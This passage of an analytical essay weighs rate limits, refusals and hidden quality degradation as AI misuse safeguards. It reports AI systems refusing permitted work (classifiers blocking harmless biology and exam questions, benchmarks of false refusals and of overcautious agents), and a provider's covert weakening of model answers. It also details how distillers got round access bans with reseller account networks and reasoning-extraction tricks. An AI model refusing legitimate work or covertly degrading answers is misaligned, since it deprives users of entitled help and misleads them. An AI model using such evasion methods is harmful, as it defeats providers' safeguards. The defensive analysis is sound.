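On April 5, Roskomnadzor threatened to block Twitter completely unless it complied by May 15. Twitter removed 91 percent of the material, and on May 17 the agency ended the slowdown on landlines but kept it on phones. Xue and colleagues see Twitter's compliance as proof that throttling works as a censorship technique. The slowdown probably helped, but Twitter also faced a fine of 8.9 million rubles and the loss of its Russian audience, so we can't tell how much the slowdown contributed. Russia evidently found the method useful, because the same month it threatened to slow Google's services over videos on YouTube.

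The Russian government used slowing again after it invaded Ukraine, but only briefly. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) draws on tests that volunteers run for the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which monitors censorship. The data suggest that providers slowed Twitter from February 26 to March 4, 2022, then stopped at about the same moment across the country and blocked the site instead. Slowing had been enough to pressure a company, but the government seems to have decided it was too weak to keep Russians off Twitter altogether.

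Blocking also had gaps, because each Russian provider carried out the government's blocks in its own way. OONI found that people on some networks could still open sites that other networks blocked. The slowdown was more uniform because Roskomnadzor controlled the equipment centrally. How completely a delay or a ban works therefore depends partly on who enforces it.

### Whom does a slowdown discourage?

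Xue and colleagues measured speeds, not how many people gave up on Twitter. But if only skilled users could avoid the slowdown, it must have affected ordinary users more than determined ones. This suits a censor, who mostly wants to shrink an audience and can tolerate a few thousand experts reading what they like.

An AI provider trying to prevent misuse has the opposite problem, because it is worried about the determined minority. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for exploits, ten of them are criminals, and a long wait drives away half of the honest users but none of the criminals. The provider has lost 495 honest users and prevented no crime, and the criminals' share of the remaining users has doubled to about 2 percent.

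The numbers are invented, and a delay would deter some criminals. An impulsive teenager might well give up where a professional would not. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how much of the expected harm comes from impatient people. That share is probably larger for petty fraud than for weapons.

The Twitter case also suggests that slow service could be used to pressure people who are able to comply. A provider could slow an account until its owner proves who she is. The security engineer from the earlier example would have a good reason to prove her identity, while an attacker would look for another way to get access.

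### Many accounts

The most obvious way to avoid a limit on one account is to use several. With the example token bucket (50,000 tokens, refilling at 10,000 a minute), someone who divides a task of *K* tokens evenly among *N* accounts has to wait at least

(*K*/*N* − 50,000) / 10,000 minutes

For the 100-million-token task, this gives:

| Accounts | Minimum wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 days |
| 10 | 16.6 hours |
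| 100 | 95 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes |
| 2,000 | None |

Mass fraud is easy to divide among many accounts, but the steps of a network intrusion mostly have to happen in order, so extra accounts raise the intruder's total allowance without letting the steps run at the same time.

A delay on each answer can be harder to evade with extra accounts than a cap on volume. When each step depends on the answer to the last, a person with 100 accounts waits as long as a person with one. An attacker could use the other accounts to try different approaches at the same time, which would improve the odds of success but not shorten any single attempt. However, the provider would have to delay every account the attacker might use, and few honest customers would accept a wait long enough to hinder an attacker.

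### What the distillation campaigns showed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of distilling its model, attributing more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Under the example limit, one account would need about six years to complete 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted could finish in a little over two hours if they shared the exchanges evenly.

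A provider could not fix this by tightening the limit. To stretch the same work to 30 days, it would have to cut the refill rate to about 30 tokens a minute on every account. An honest programmer would then need more than a year to finish a 16-million-token task.

The three companies also got around an outright denial of access. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the companies bought it through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The campaigns therefore don't show that denying access works better than rate limits, since both depended on Anthropic knowing who its customers were.

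They also show how quickly an organized user can adapt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

But using so many accounts also left evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, and the campaigns repeated similar prompts tens of thousands of times. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Spreading work over many accounts makes it faster but gives the provider more chances to notice that the accounts are connected. A provider would lose this advantage if it examined each account separately, or if it couldn't see traffic on other companies' systems, because the resellers also reached Claude through outside cloud platforms. Anthropic says it now shares technical clues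 with those platforms and with other AI developers.

### Limits, bans and the price of a new account

A rate limit can still help against this kind of campaign by reducing what an attacker gets from each account before the provider bans it. If the provider bans every account *T* minutes after its first use, one account can yield at most *b* + *rT* tokens, where *b* is the size of the bucket and *r* is the refill rate. An attacker who needs *K* tokens must therefore go through at least

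*K* / (*b* + *rT*) accounts

The table applies this to 16 million exchanges, or 32 billion tokens:

| Refill rate (tokens per minute) | Ban after two hours | Ban after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,600 accounts | 2,200 accounts |
| 1,000 | 188,000 accounts | 21,500 accounts |

A limit ten times stricter makes the attacker use seven to ten times as many accounts, and banning accounts faster has a similar effect. Banning an account within two hours of its first activity is ambitious, but Anthropic has done it for some of the tens of thousands of accounts it has banned for distillation, according to Xu (许, 2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

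Whether needing 188,000 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to open one. At a dollar each, the accounts would cost $188,000, which is little for a company training a leading model. If an identity check raises the price to $100, they would cost nearly $19 million, and finding that many convincing identities may be harder than paying for them. A provider should usually choose to double the cost of a fake account rather than halve everyone's allowance. The two have about the same effect on the attacker, but an honest customer opens an account only once and would face the lower allowance all the time.

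The formula assumes that the provider eventually catches every account. If some go unnoticed for months, the attacker needs far fewer accounts. The formula is also less useful for harms that require relatively few answers. A person who needs 100 answers of 2,000 tokens can get them from one account in 15 minutes under the looser limit and in two and a half hours under the stricter one, so even a ban within two hours may come too late.

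### Removing what the attacker wants

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports much better results from defenses the company introduced later in the year, with early evidence suggesting that they cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. These tokens make up the text that Claude writes while it works toward an answer. Distillers want this text because it shows another model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

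This is the best evidence so far that a provider can resist a large, well-funded effort to get around its restrictions. But the count includes only extraction that Anthropic recognizes, so a campaign it missed would make the defenses look better than they are. The range is also wide, with a distiller getting between a hundredth and a tenth of what it got before.

A large cut in reasoning tokens also doesn't mean an equally large cut in what a rival can learn. Xu reports that Anthropic trained models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent, and one trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent. Part of both scores presumably reflects what the models could do before this training. Still, a distiller who gets only summaries seems to lose some of the benefit, but far from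 all of it.

Slower service played a small part in these defenses. As Xu describes them, they have three layers:

1. Anthropic restricts access to the reasoning itself. For example, new API accounts can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation in ways that distillers had used to expose it.
2. Classifiers look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. Anthropic says they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests.
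3. Repeated attempts become more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Anthropic's figure covers the new methods together, so it doesn't show how much the tighter limits added. The first layer probably did more, because extra accounts don't weaken it. A second account doubles a user's allowance, but it doesn't help if neither account can see the full reasoning. At first, the restriction applied only to API accounts opened after August 31. Anthropic has since applied it to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which removes the advantage of holding an old one.

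Usage limits work better in the third layer than they would alone. The provider applies them only after an account has repeatedly tried to extract reasoning, so they have little effect on honest customers. They also slow down the attacker's search for a method that works, because someone limited to ten failed attempts a day will take longer to find one than someone who can make 1,000.

Other developers face the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that manipulated OpenAI's models into outputting their hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July. If the operation was collecting usable data from the start, it may have done so for weeks before OpenAI stopped it.

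These defenses also cost the provider money. According to Xu, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That is dozens of times the 32 billion tokens in the example, so either distillation has grown a lot since February or the exchanges are much longer than 2,000 tokens. Companies that sell by the token have a financial reason not to look too closely at their largest customers.

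### Resold access

Resellers serve criminals as well as AI companies. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using software that was designed to test a company's own defenses and that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

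A reseller's customers don't deal with the AI company directly, so they never go through its identity check. The company sees only the reseller's accounts, where one person's requests may be mixed with many other people's. This weakens every measure that depends on an account's history. A monitoring system designed to detect 100 suspicious requests from one person may register only three on each of 33 accounts. If the company slows or bans those accounts, it also affects customers who bought cheap access and did nothing else wrong.

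A limit can still hurt the reseller's business. If each account yields less before the provider bans it, the reseller has to replace accounts more often and will probably raise its prices. The increase would hardly matter to a criminal who needs a few hundred answers, but it might matter to one who runs agents against thousands of companies.

Slower service could even make attacks harder to detect. According to Martin, the NCSC finds that these AI attacks are noisy and therefore easy for defenders to spot. An attacker on a tight allowance would have to choose each step more carefully, and might set off fewer alarms. No one has measured this, but the possibility gives providers a reason to doubt that fewer requests always mean less danger.

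### Switching to another model

The other route in the NCSC's warning is to use open models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't slow it down, monitor it or ban the user. Even a perfect identity check on Claude or GPT wouldn't affect this use.

Open models are less capable than closed ones, which protects against this kind of substitution, but the gap is a matter of months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the leading closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared general benchmark scores and found that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two estimates measure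 different abilities, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk.

The lag limits how much time any restriction can buy. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and open models match it *L* months later. If the provider introduces a restriction *a* months after releasing the model, it can keep the ability from a capable attacker for at most

*L* − *a* months

With a lag of six and a half months in cybersecurity, a restriction that starts on release day can gain six and a half months, and one that starts four months later can gain two and a half. With a lag of three months, the later restriction would start too late to gain any time.

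This applies to denial as well as throttling. In this example, even a perfect refusal delays an attacker who is willing to switch models by only about 200 days, until a capable open model is available. If a rate limit instead stretches the task to 6.9 days, the attacker can finish without waiting for an open model. The lag therefore narrows the difference between strong and weak restrictions, but denial can still cause almost 30 times as much delay if the attacker can't get around it first.

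Once open models have caught up, a restriction mostly affects people who want to use the original provider anyway, such as companies with contracts and compliance rules. The provider should then loosen it, as Anthropic's July policy does for finding flaws. If a restriction never expires, the burden on honest users grows over time relative to the harm it prevents.

The real delay can be longer than these estimates for several reasons. Raschka compared open models with closed models that the public can use, so an ability that a company reserves for vetted partners may take longer to reach the open ones. An open model may also match a closed one on average but remain worse at the particular task an attacker needs. Running a large model takes expensive hardware or a cloud company willing to rent it out, which may deter an individual more than a criminal group.

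Distillation can shorten the delay. Anthropic argues that it has helped overseas developers keep pace with US companies, and that these developers release the resulting models without comparable safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model according to Raschka, comes from Moonshot, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. The accusation came months before that model, so it isn't evidence of how Moonshot trained it. But if Anthropic is right about the general effect, limits on large-scale copying may improve safety more by keeping open models further behind than by stopping any individual attacker. Most leading providers would have to take part because, as Xu notes, distillers can switch to a model with weaker protection.

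A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use the time. A company that learns of a flaw when a restricted model finds it can usually install a fix well before open models can find the same flaw. But the NCSC says that the weaknesses attackers are exploiting with AI are not new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen. Many of the victims already had time to protect themselves, so a longer delay might not have helped them.

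## Should users be told when their service is reduced?

Attackers who notice a restriction look for a way around it, so a provider may be tempted to weaken its answers without telling anyone. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and gave it up within two days.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Most of Fable 5's classifiers openly pass flagged requests to an older model. Anthropic wrote in the first version of the model's system card that Fable 5 would instead keep answering requests about frontier AI development, but less effectively, and that users would not see this safeguard. Goldman (2026) notes in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that this disclosure was deep inside the 319-page document.

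The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original passage, which named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding instructions the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push it toward or away from some behavior.
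- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the provider can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Those organizations could have been affected often. If they sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened service on up to 30 percent of their requests. They may well send more, which would lower the share.

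Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop companies that are willing to break it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries.

Critics responded within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would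 widen its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologized. It announced that flagged requests would get the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. It also pointed users to ways to report mistaken flags, including an appeal form for API requests. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

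### The case for secrecy

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower, so it would make fewer mistakes and the company could launch sooner. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users would get more false alarms.

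Hiding a limit does make it harder for attackers to probe. Suppose one phrasing in 50 gets past a classifier. If the limit is visible, an attacker learns at once whether each attempt failed, and needs about 50 tries to find a phrasing that works. If it is hidden, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is any good, which could mean running an experiment for days if the question is about training a large model.

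A hidden limit can also waste an attacker's time because someone who thinks they are getting full service has no reason to open another account or switch to an open model. MiniMax, which adapted to a new Claude release within a day, might have reacted just as fast to a visible restriction.

But Anthropic published the policy and hid only the individual decisions. The companies it was most worried about surely read its system cards, so they would have known to check their results. That weakens the case for secrecy, because sophisticated developers can run tests that an ordinary customer can't afford.

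Weakening a model without obvious side effects also takes some work. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The company found no such increase in distress with the version it launched. Users might have noticed a cruder intervention, even though it was meant to deceive them.

### The case against secrecy

The most direct harm is that people act on bad answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the problem from the point of view of a small business. Jonathon Ready runs a travel app and trained some of its AI components himself. If Claude gives him poor advice about them, he can't tell whether the model was confused, his problem has no solution, or a hidden policy took effect. He also doubts that "frontier AI development" has a clear boundary, since ordinary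 startups now adapt models that were research projects five years ago.

Hidden limits also make people suspicious of answers that the provider never touched. These suspicions are hard to judge. Suppose that Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5 percent of difficult requests on its own, and to every request that the safeguard affects. If the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of a user's requests, it causes about 0.6 percent of the poor answers she sees. If it affects 30 percent of her requests, it causes about 90 percent of them. The 5 percent is invented, but the difference is so large that an individual user can learn very little from the average.

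Mowshowitz thinks this suspicion does more damage than the limit itself. If people worry about 3 percent of requests when the safeguard affects only 0.03 percent, users doubt a hundred answers for every one that Anthropic weakens. He would rather have a visible limit that triggers ten times as often. Anthropic was also in a poor position to ask for trust, because developers had complained earlier in the year that it had quietly made changes that worsened its coding tool, Claude Code.

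Secrecy also keeps providers from correcting mistakes. Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, so the provider never hears about false alarms. Many people claimed online that the safeguard was affecting far more than 0.03 percent of traffic, but neither they nor Anthropic could easily prove who was right.

Anthropic had a safety reason for limiting its competitors' research, but it would also have profited from doing so, which makes a hidden limit worse. If the limit is visible, researchers can at least collect examples and check whether the company restricts work that poses no danger.

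In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company already inhibits some answers in ways users can't see. Training makes models avoid certain subjects, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know exactly what it has suppressed. But a weakness from training is present for everyone, including researchers who test the model, so published scores reflect it. A limit that switches on for selected requests can affect only particular customers without changing published scores.

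### A distiller, a researcher and a hospital

The case for secrecy is strongest when the user is a distiller. A company that collects millions of answers automatically won't read most of them, so weakened answers could end up in its training data. If each weakened answer came with a notice, the company's software could discard it. But a distiller can also check for weakened answers without a notice, by including problems with known solutions, comparing answers across its accounts, and testing the model it trains. Anthropic used visible fallback for suspected distillation from the start. Its later restriction on access to Claude's full reasoning doesn't depend on secrecy, because knowing about the restriction doesn't reveal the reasoning.

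A classifier might mistake a university researcher's work on how small models learn for frontier development. With a visible fallback, she would lose a few minutes, and could use the answer from Opus, try another company's model or file an appeal. A hidden limit might make her spend weeks on flawed training code, or wrongly conclude that a promising method doesn't work.

The hidden limit can be narrower, however, so it would affect fewer researchers. If the visible limit flags ten times as many innocent requests, the hidden one is better for researchers only when a silently weakened answer does less than ten times as much harm as an announced downgrade. If the downgrade wastes ten minutes, the weakened answer would have to waste less than 100. One faulty experiment could easily waste more than that, so I expect most researchers would prefer the visible limit.

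The third user is a developer at a hospital who is training a small model to spot dangerous drug combinations. If a hidden safeguard mistakes this for frontier AI development, the resulting flawed code could affect patients who have never used Claude. If Claude refuses openly, the developer knows to get help elsewhere. If the hospital's finished software calls an AI model, a refusal with a stated reason also lets the software pass the case to a doctor.

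An unannounced drop in quality can be large. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service but only about 37 percent through each reseller. A hospital that tested the official model and then bought access from one of these resellers would expect about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and get about 63. The resellers weren't applying a safety policy, and the scores alone don't show what caused the drop.

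Secrecy therefore harms the researcher and the hospital without stopping any misuse. Its benefit is uncertain even against the distiller. A provider can get part of that benefit by keeping its classifier's details secret while still telling users when it has reduced their service and in what broad category.

### Late answers and wrong answers

Hiding a delay is less harmful than hiding a drop in quality. Someone who waits ten minutes for a correct answer can see that it is late, even if they don't know why, and can use it safely when it arrives. If quality drops instead, the user may get a wrong answer that looks right and rely on it for months.

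Weakened answers also vary in how misleading they are. A user who is secretly switched to an older model still gets that model's best attempt, whereas a model told to insert errors gives an answer designed to fail. Anthropic's hidden safeguard seems to have been somewhere in between, since the company wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" but deliberately made it less effective.

A hidden delay can still be dangerous in an emergency. Verizon's throttling of a fire department showed the danger of slow service, even though that limit was in the contract. The hospital's software might need an answer within seconds, and its developer can't arrange a backup without knowing that delays are possible. So providers should disclose delays too, but the case for disclosing weakened content is stronger.

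### Could outsiders detect hidden degradation?

Researchers eventually caught Comcast and the mobile carriers by measuring their networks. Similar audits of AI services have appeared since 2025. They mostly look for companies that secretly serve a cheaper model to save money, but someone looking for a hidden safety limit would face many of the same problems.

The early results were discouraging. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to tell whether a service had replaced a model with a quantized version, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, such programs had told completely different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. A statistical test that compares many answers from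 two sources did better on some large models, but it also fell to chance when the provider used the quantized version for only 20 percent of requests.

Users can't detect a reduced service by comparing answers word for word. Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most likely next token, which should in theory give the same answer every time. But across 100 requests, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same models on the team's own computers, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

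Newer methods are far better at catching a complete swap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. With 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models they examined most closely, and each audit cost less than five cents.

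The fingerprint can also change when the model doesn't. When Miao and colleagues added instructions about the style or format of answers to an unchanged DeepSeek model, their test wrongly reported a mismatch at least 99 percent of the time. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by checking which software tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. This test caught every swap among 630 pairs of models. When honest providers added their own instructions, it wrongly flagged them 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 53 percent for two older tests based on text.

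None of these fingerprints would reliably detect a limit like the one on Fable 5, because that limit depended on the subject of the request. Asking a model to pick a color wouldn't trigger a classifier for AI development, so the model would pass the test. An auditor would have to ask real questions about AI development and compare the answers with those from a version of the same model without the safeguard, which usually only the provider has.

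Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, found a way to avoid needing a trusted reference. They wanted to know whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort that customers pay for, meaning how much a model works on a problem before answering. Their test, called SWAP, sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid level and once at a lower one. If the reseller secretly treats both requests the same, either answer is equally likely to be better. The paid answer would then win seven times in a row, ignoring ties, with a probability of only

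(1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.8%

In a controlled trial, SWAP approved every honest service and wrongly approved 3.7 percent of the downgraded ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model. SWAP could certify only 20 of the 27 models the team tried.

An auditor could adapt this idea by sending the same question from a suspect account and a new one. If the new account consistently gets better answers, the provider is probably treating the two differently. But if the limit depends only on the question, both accounts will get equally weak answers and the auditor won't detect the limit.

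### Why quality is harder to measure than speed

The Wehe app could take at least 100 speed samples from a single replay of a video. A difficult question to an AI model often yields just one result, right or wrong, and the result may change on the next attempt. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a tester needs roughly this many answers from each version of the service:

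*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a model that normally succeeds 80 percent of the time, this gives:

| Success rate under the hidden limit | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |

A large drop is easy to detect, but a provider that wanted to avoid detection could make the drop small or apply it only some of the time. If the drop from 80 to 40 percent affected one test question in ten, the average would fall by four points, and the tester would need about 1,700 answers from each version instead of 20. If the test used long tasks at $10 each, detecting even a drop from 80 to 70 percent would cost about $5,800.

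Old measurements are also a poor guide to what a model should be able to do today. SWAP compared two effort levels of one model on four dates and found that the gap in accuracy ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points, although the test setup stayed the same. An auditor who compared this month's answers with last month's could mistake an ordinary change for a hidden limit, or miss a real one. Testing both versions at the same time avoids this problem but requires access to both.

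A more promising approach is for the provider to prove what it is running. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and model weights are in use. In their test with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced total output by less than 3 percent. Such a certificate would help against a hidden safeguard only if someone had also inspected the certified software for code that weakens selected answers. A provider that wanted to keep its code private could show it to an outside auditor, and customers could then check that the service was still running the version the auditor approved.

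## When is reduced service better than refusal?

A provider that announces its limits still has to decide whether to give flagged users a slower or weaker service or refuse them entirely. Refusal stops more misuse, but it also turns away people whom the classifier flags by mistake. The choice depends on a few numbers, and readers can replace the illustrative ones below with their own.

### A break-even calculation

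Suppose a model has one million users, 100 of whom want to misuse it. A classifier catches 99 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 misusers and 9,999 innocent users, or 101 innocent people for each misuser. Four more quantities matter:

- *v* is the value of full service to an innocent user.
- *h* is the harm that a misuser causes with full service.
- *a* is the share of the value that survives reduced service.
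- *g* is the share of the harm that survives reduced service.

If the provider refuses everyone it flags, these users gain nothing and do no harm. If it reduces their service instead, the innocent users gain 9,999*va* in total and the misusers cause 99*hg* of harm. Reduced service is better when 9,999*va* is larger than 99*hg*, which means

*h*/*v* < 101 × *a*/*g*

If reduced service preserves half of the value and a tenth of the harm, it is better than refusal as long as the harm from one misuser is less than about 505 times the value to one innocent user (101 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 505).

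The provider could also ignore the flags and give everyone full service. By the same reasoning, reduced service beats full service when *h*/*v* is above 101 × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *g*), which is about 56 here. Full service is therefore best below 56, reduced service between 56 and 505, and refusal above 505. The middle range exists only if *a* is larger than *g*, which means the restriction must remove a larger share of the harm than of the value.

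Suppose full service is worth $100 to an innocent user, and a petty fraudster would do $20,000 of damage with it. Reduced service gives the innocent users about $500,000 of value and lets the fraudsters do $198,000 of damage, so it is better than refusal. Now suppose instead that each misuser has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of $10 million. The innocent users still gain $500,000 from reduced service, but the expected harm from flagged misusers is now $99 million. Reduced service would have to remove about 99.95 percent of the harm to be better than refusal.

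The classifier misses one misuser, who gets full service under either policy. In the disaster example, that person accounts for all $10 million of expected harm under refusal. Reduced service raises the total to $109 million.

The limit also changes a lot with the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Innocent users flagged per misuser flagged | Limit on *h*/*v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 505 |
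| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 10 | About 50 |
| 1,000 misusers instead of 100 | 10 | About 50 |
| 10 misusers instead of 100 | 1,010 | About 5,050 |
| Half of the harm survives instead of a tenth | 101 | 101 |

The case for refusal over reduced service is stronger when the classifier is more precise, because a smaller share of the people it turns away are innocent, and weaker when misuse is rarer.

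The calculation assumes that a refused user gets nothing, which is often untrue. When Claude Opus 5 blocks a message, Anthropic lets the user send it to a less capable model by hand. If the weaker model is open to everyone, an automatic fallback adds convenience but hardly any harm. Refusal prevents more harm than fallback only if the weaker model also declines.

A provider may also have to choose between releasing a model with crude restrictions and delaying its release. Anthropic says that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Mowshowitz argues that the practical alternative to the launch was getting Opus 100 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. That is a good defense of the launch for most customers, but a biologist whose questions all went to Opus gained nothing.

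### How often do AI systems refuse harmless requests?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that the false-alarm rate may be about 1 percent across all users but much higher for people who work in sensitive subjects.

The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36 percent. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

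The test ran in Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error for each of the 43 blocked questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so an automatic fallback to it would have replaced those errors with answers, though the test didn't record how many of Opus's answers were correct.

Professional evaluators also ran into refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators put the refusal rate at about 35 percent. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's fallback answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

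Most of these blocks presumably came from the classifiers, since Anthropic found that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests in its standard safety tests. Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September update would cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 percent per session for some users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The simple calculation doesn't count the loss of customers to providers with weaker safeguards.

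*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison across companies. It uses 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. One version involves a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each of the 141 prompts was given to 19 models five times.

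The models refused 20.0 percent of the harmless versions overall, but rates ranged from zero for several models to 91.5 percent for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent, up from 33.3 percent for Opus 4.6, with no gain in the riskiest group, where both models refused every prompt.

Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0 percent of the harmless prompts and 81.7 percent of the riskiest. Those risky prompts described legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't necessarily right. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 both refused all 15 requests in a separate set that any safe model should refuse. Because the two models caught plainly harmful requests equally well, the break-even limit depends only on false alarms, and it would be about 25 times as high for Opus 4.7 as for Grok 4.20. A provider with an imprecise filter has the most to gain from replacing refusals with a fallback. A broader filter might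 be worth its extra false alarms against disguised requests, which the test didn't include.

Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model manages a chain of scientific software, one refusal stops the whole chain. The loss can be far greater than the value of a single answer, so even a mediocre substitute may be worth having.

Agents also tend to be too cautious outside biology. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) used 106 scenarios to test whether agents proceed or hold back when about to act. They held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have proceeded and proceeded in 1.0 percent of the cases where they should have held back. The benchmark includes twice as many scenarios designed to provoke excess caution as excess boldness, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

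### How much harm the fallback leaves

The share of harm that remains, *g*, depends on how good the fallback model is. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 built a working exploit about a tenth as often as Mythos 5, which suggests a *g* of 0.10. Opus 5 succeeded 59 percent as often as Mythos 5. A provider that routinely replaced its fallback with the latest second-best model could therefore make reduced service much riskier without changing any rule.

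Success rates can also understate *g*, because a skilled attacker might be able to finish by hand an attack that the model only partly completes. On the Firefox test, Anthropic gave half marks for partial control of the program. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2 percent of attempts, almost as often as Mythos 5 (90.0 percent).

What attackers can get elsewhere matters too. If a refused attacker would turn to another tool, the provider should count only the harm that its own model adds:

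*g* = (fallback − outside tool) / (full model − outside tool)

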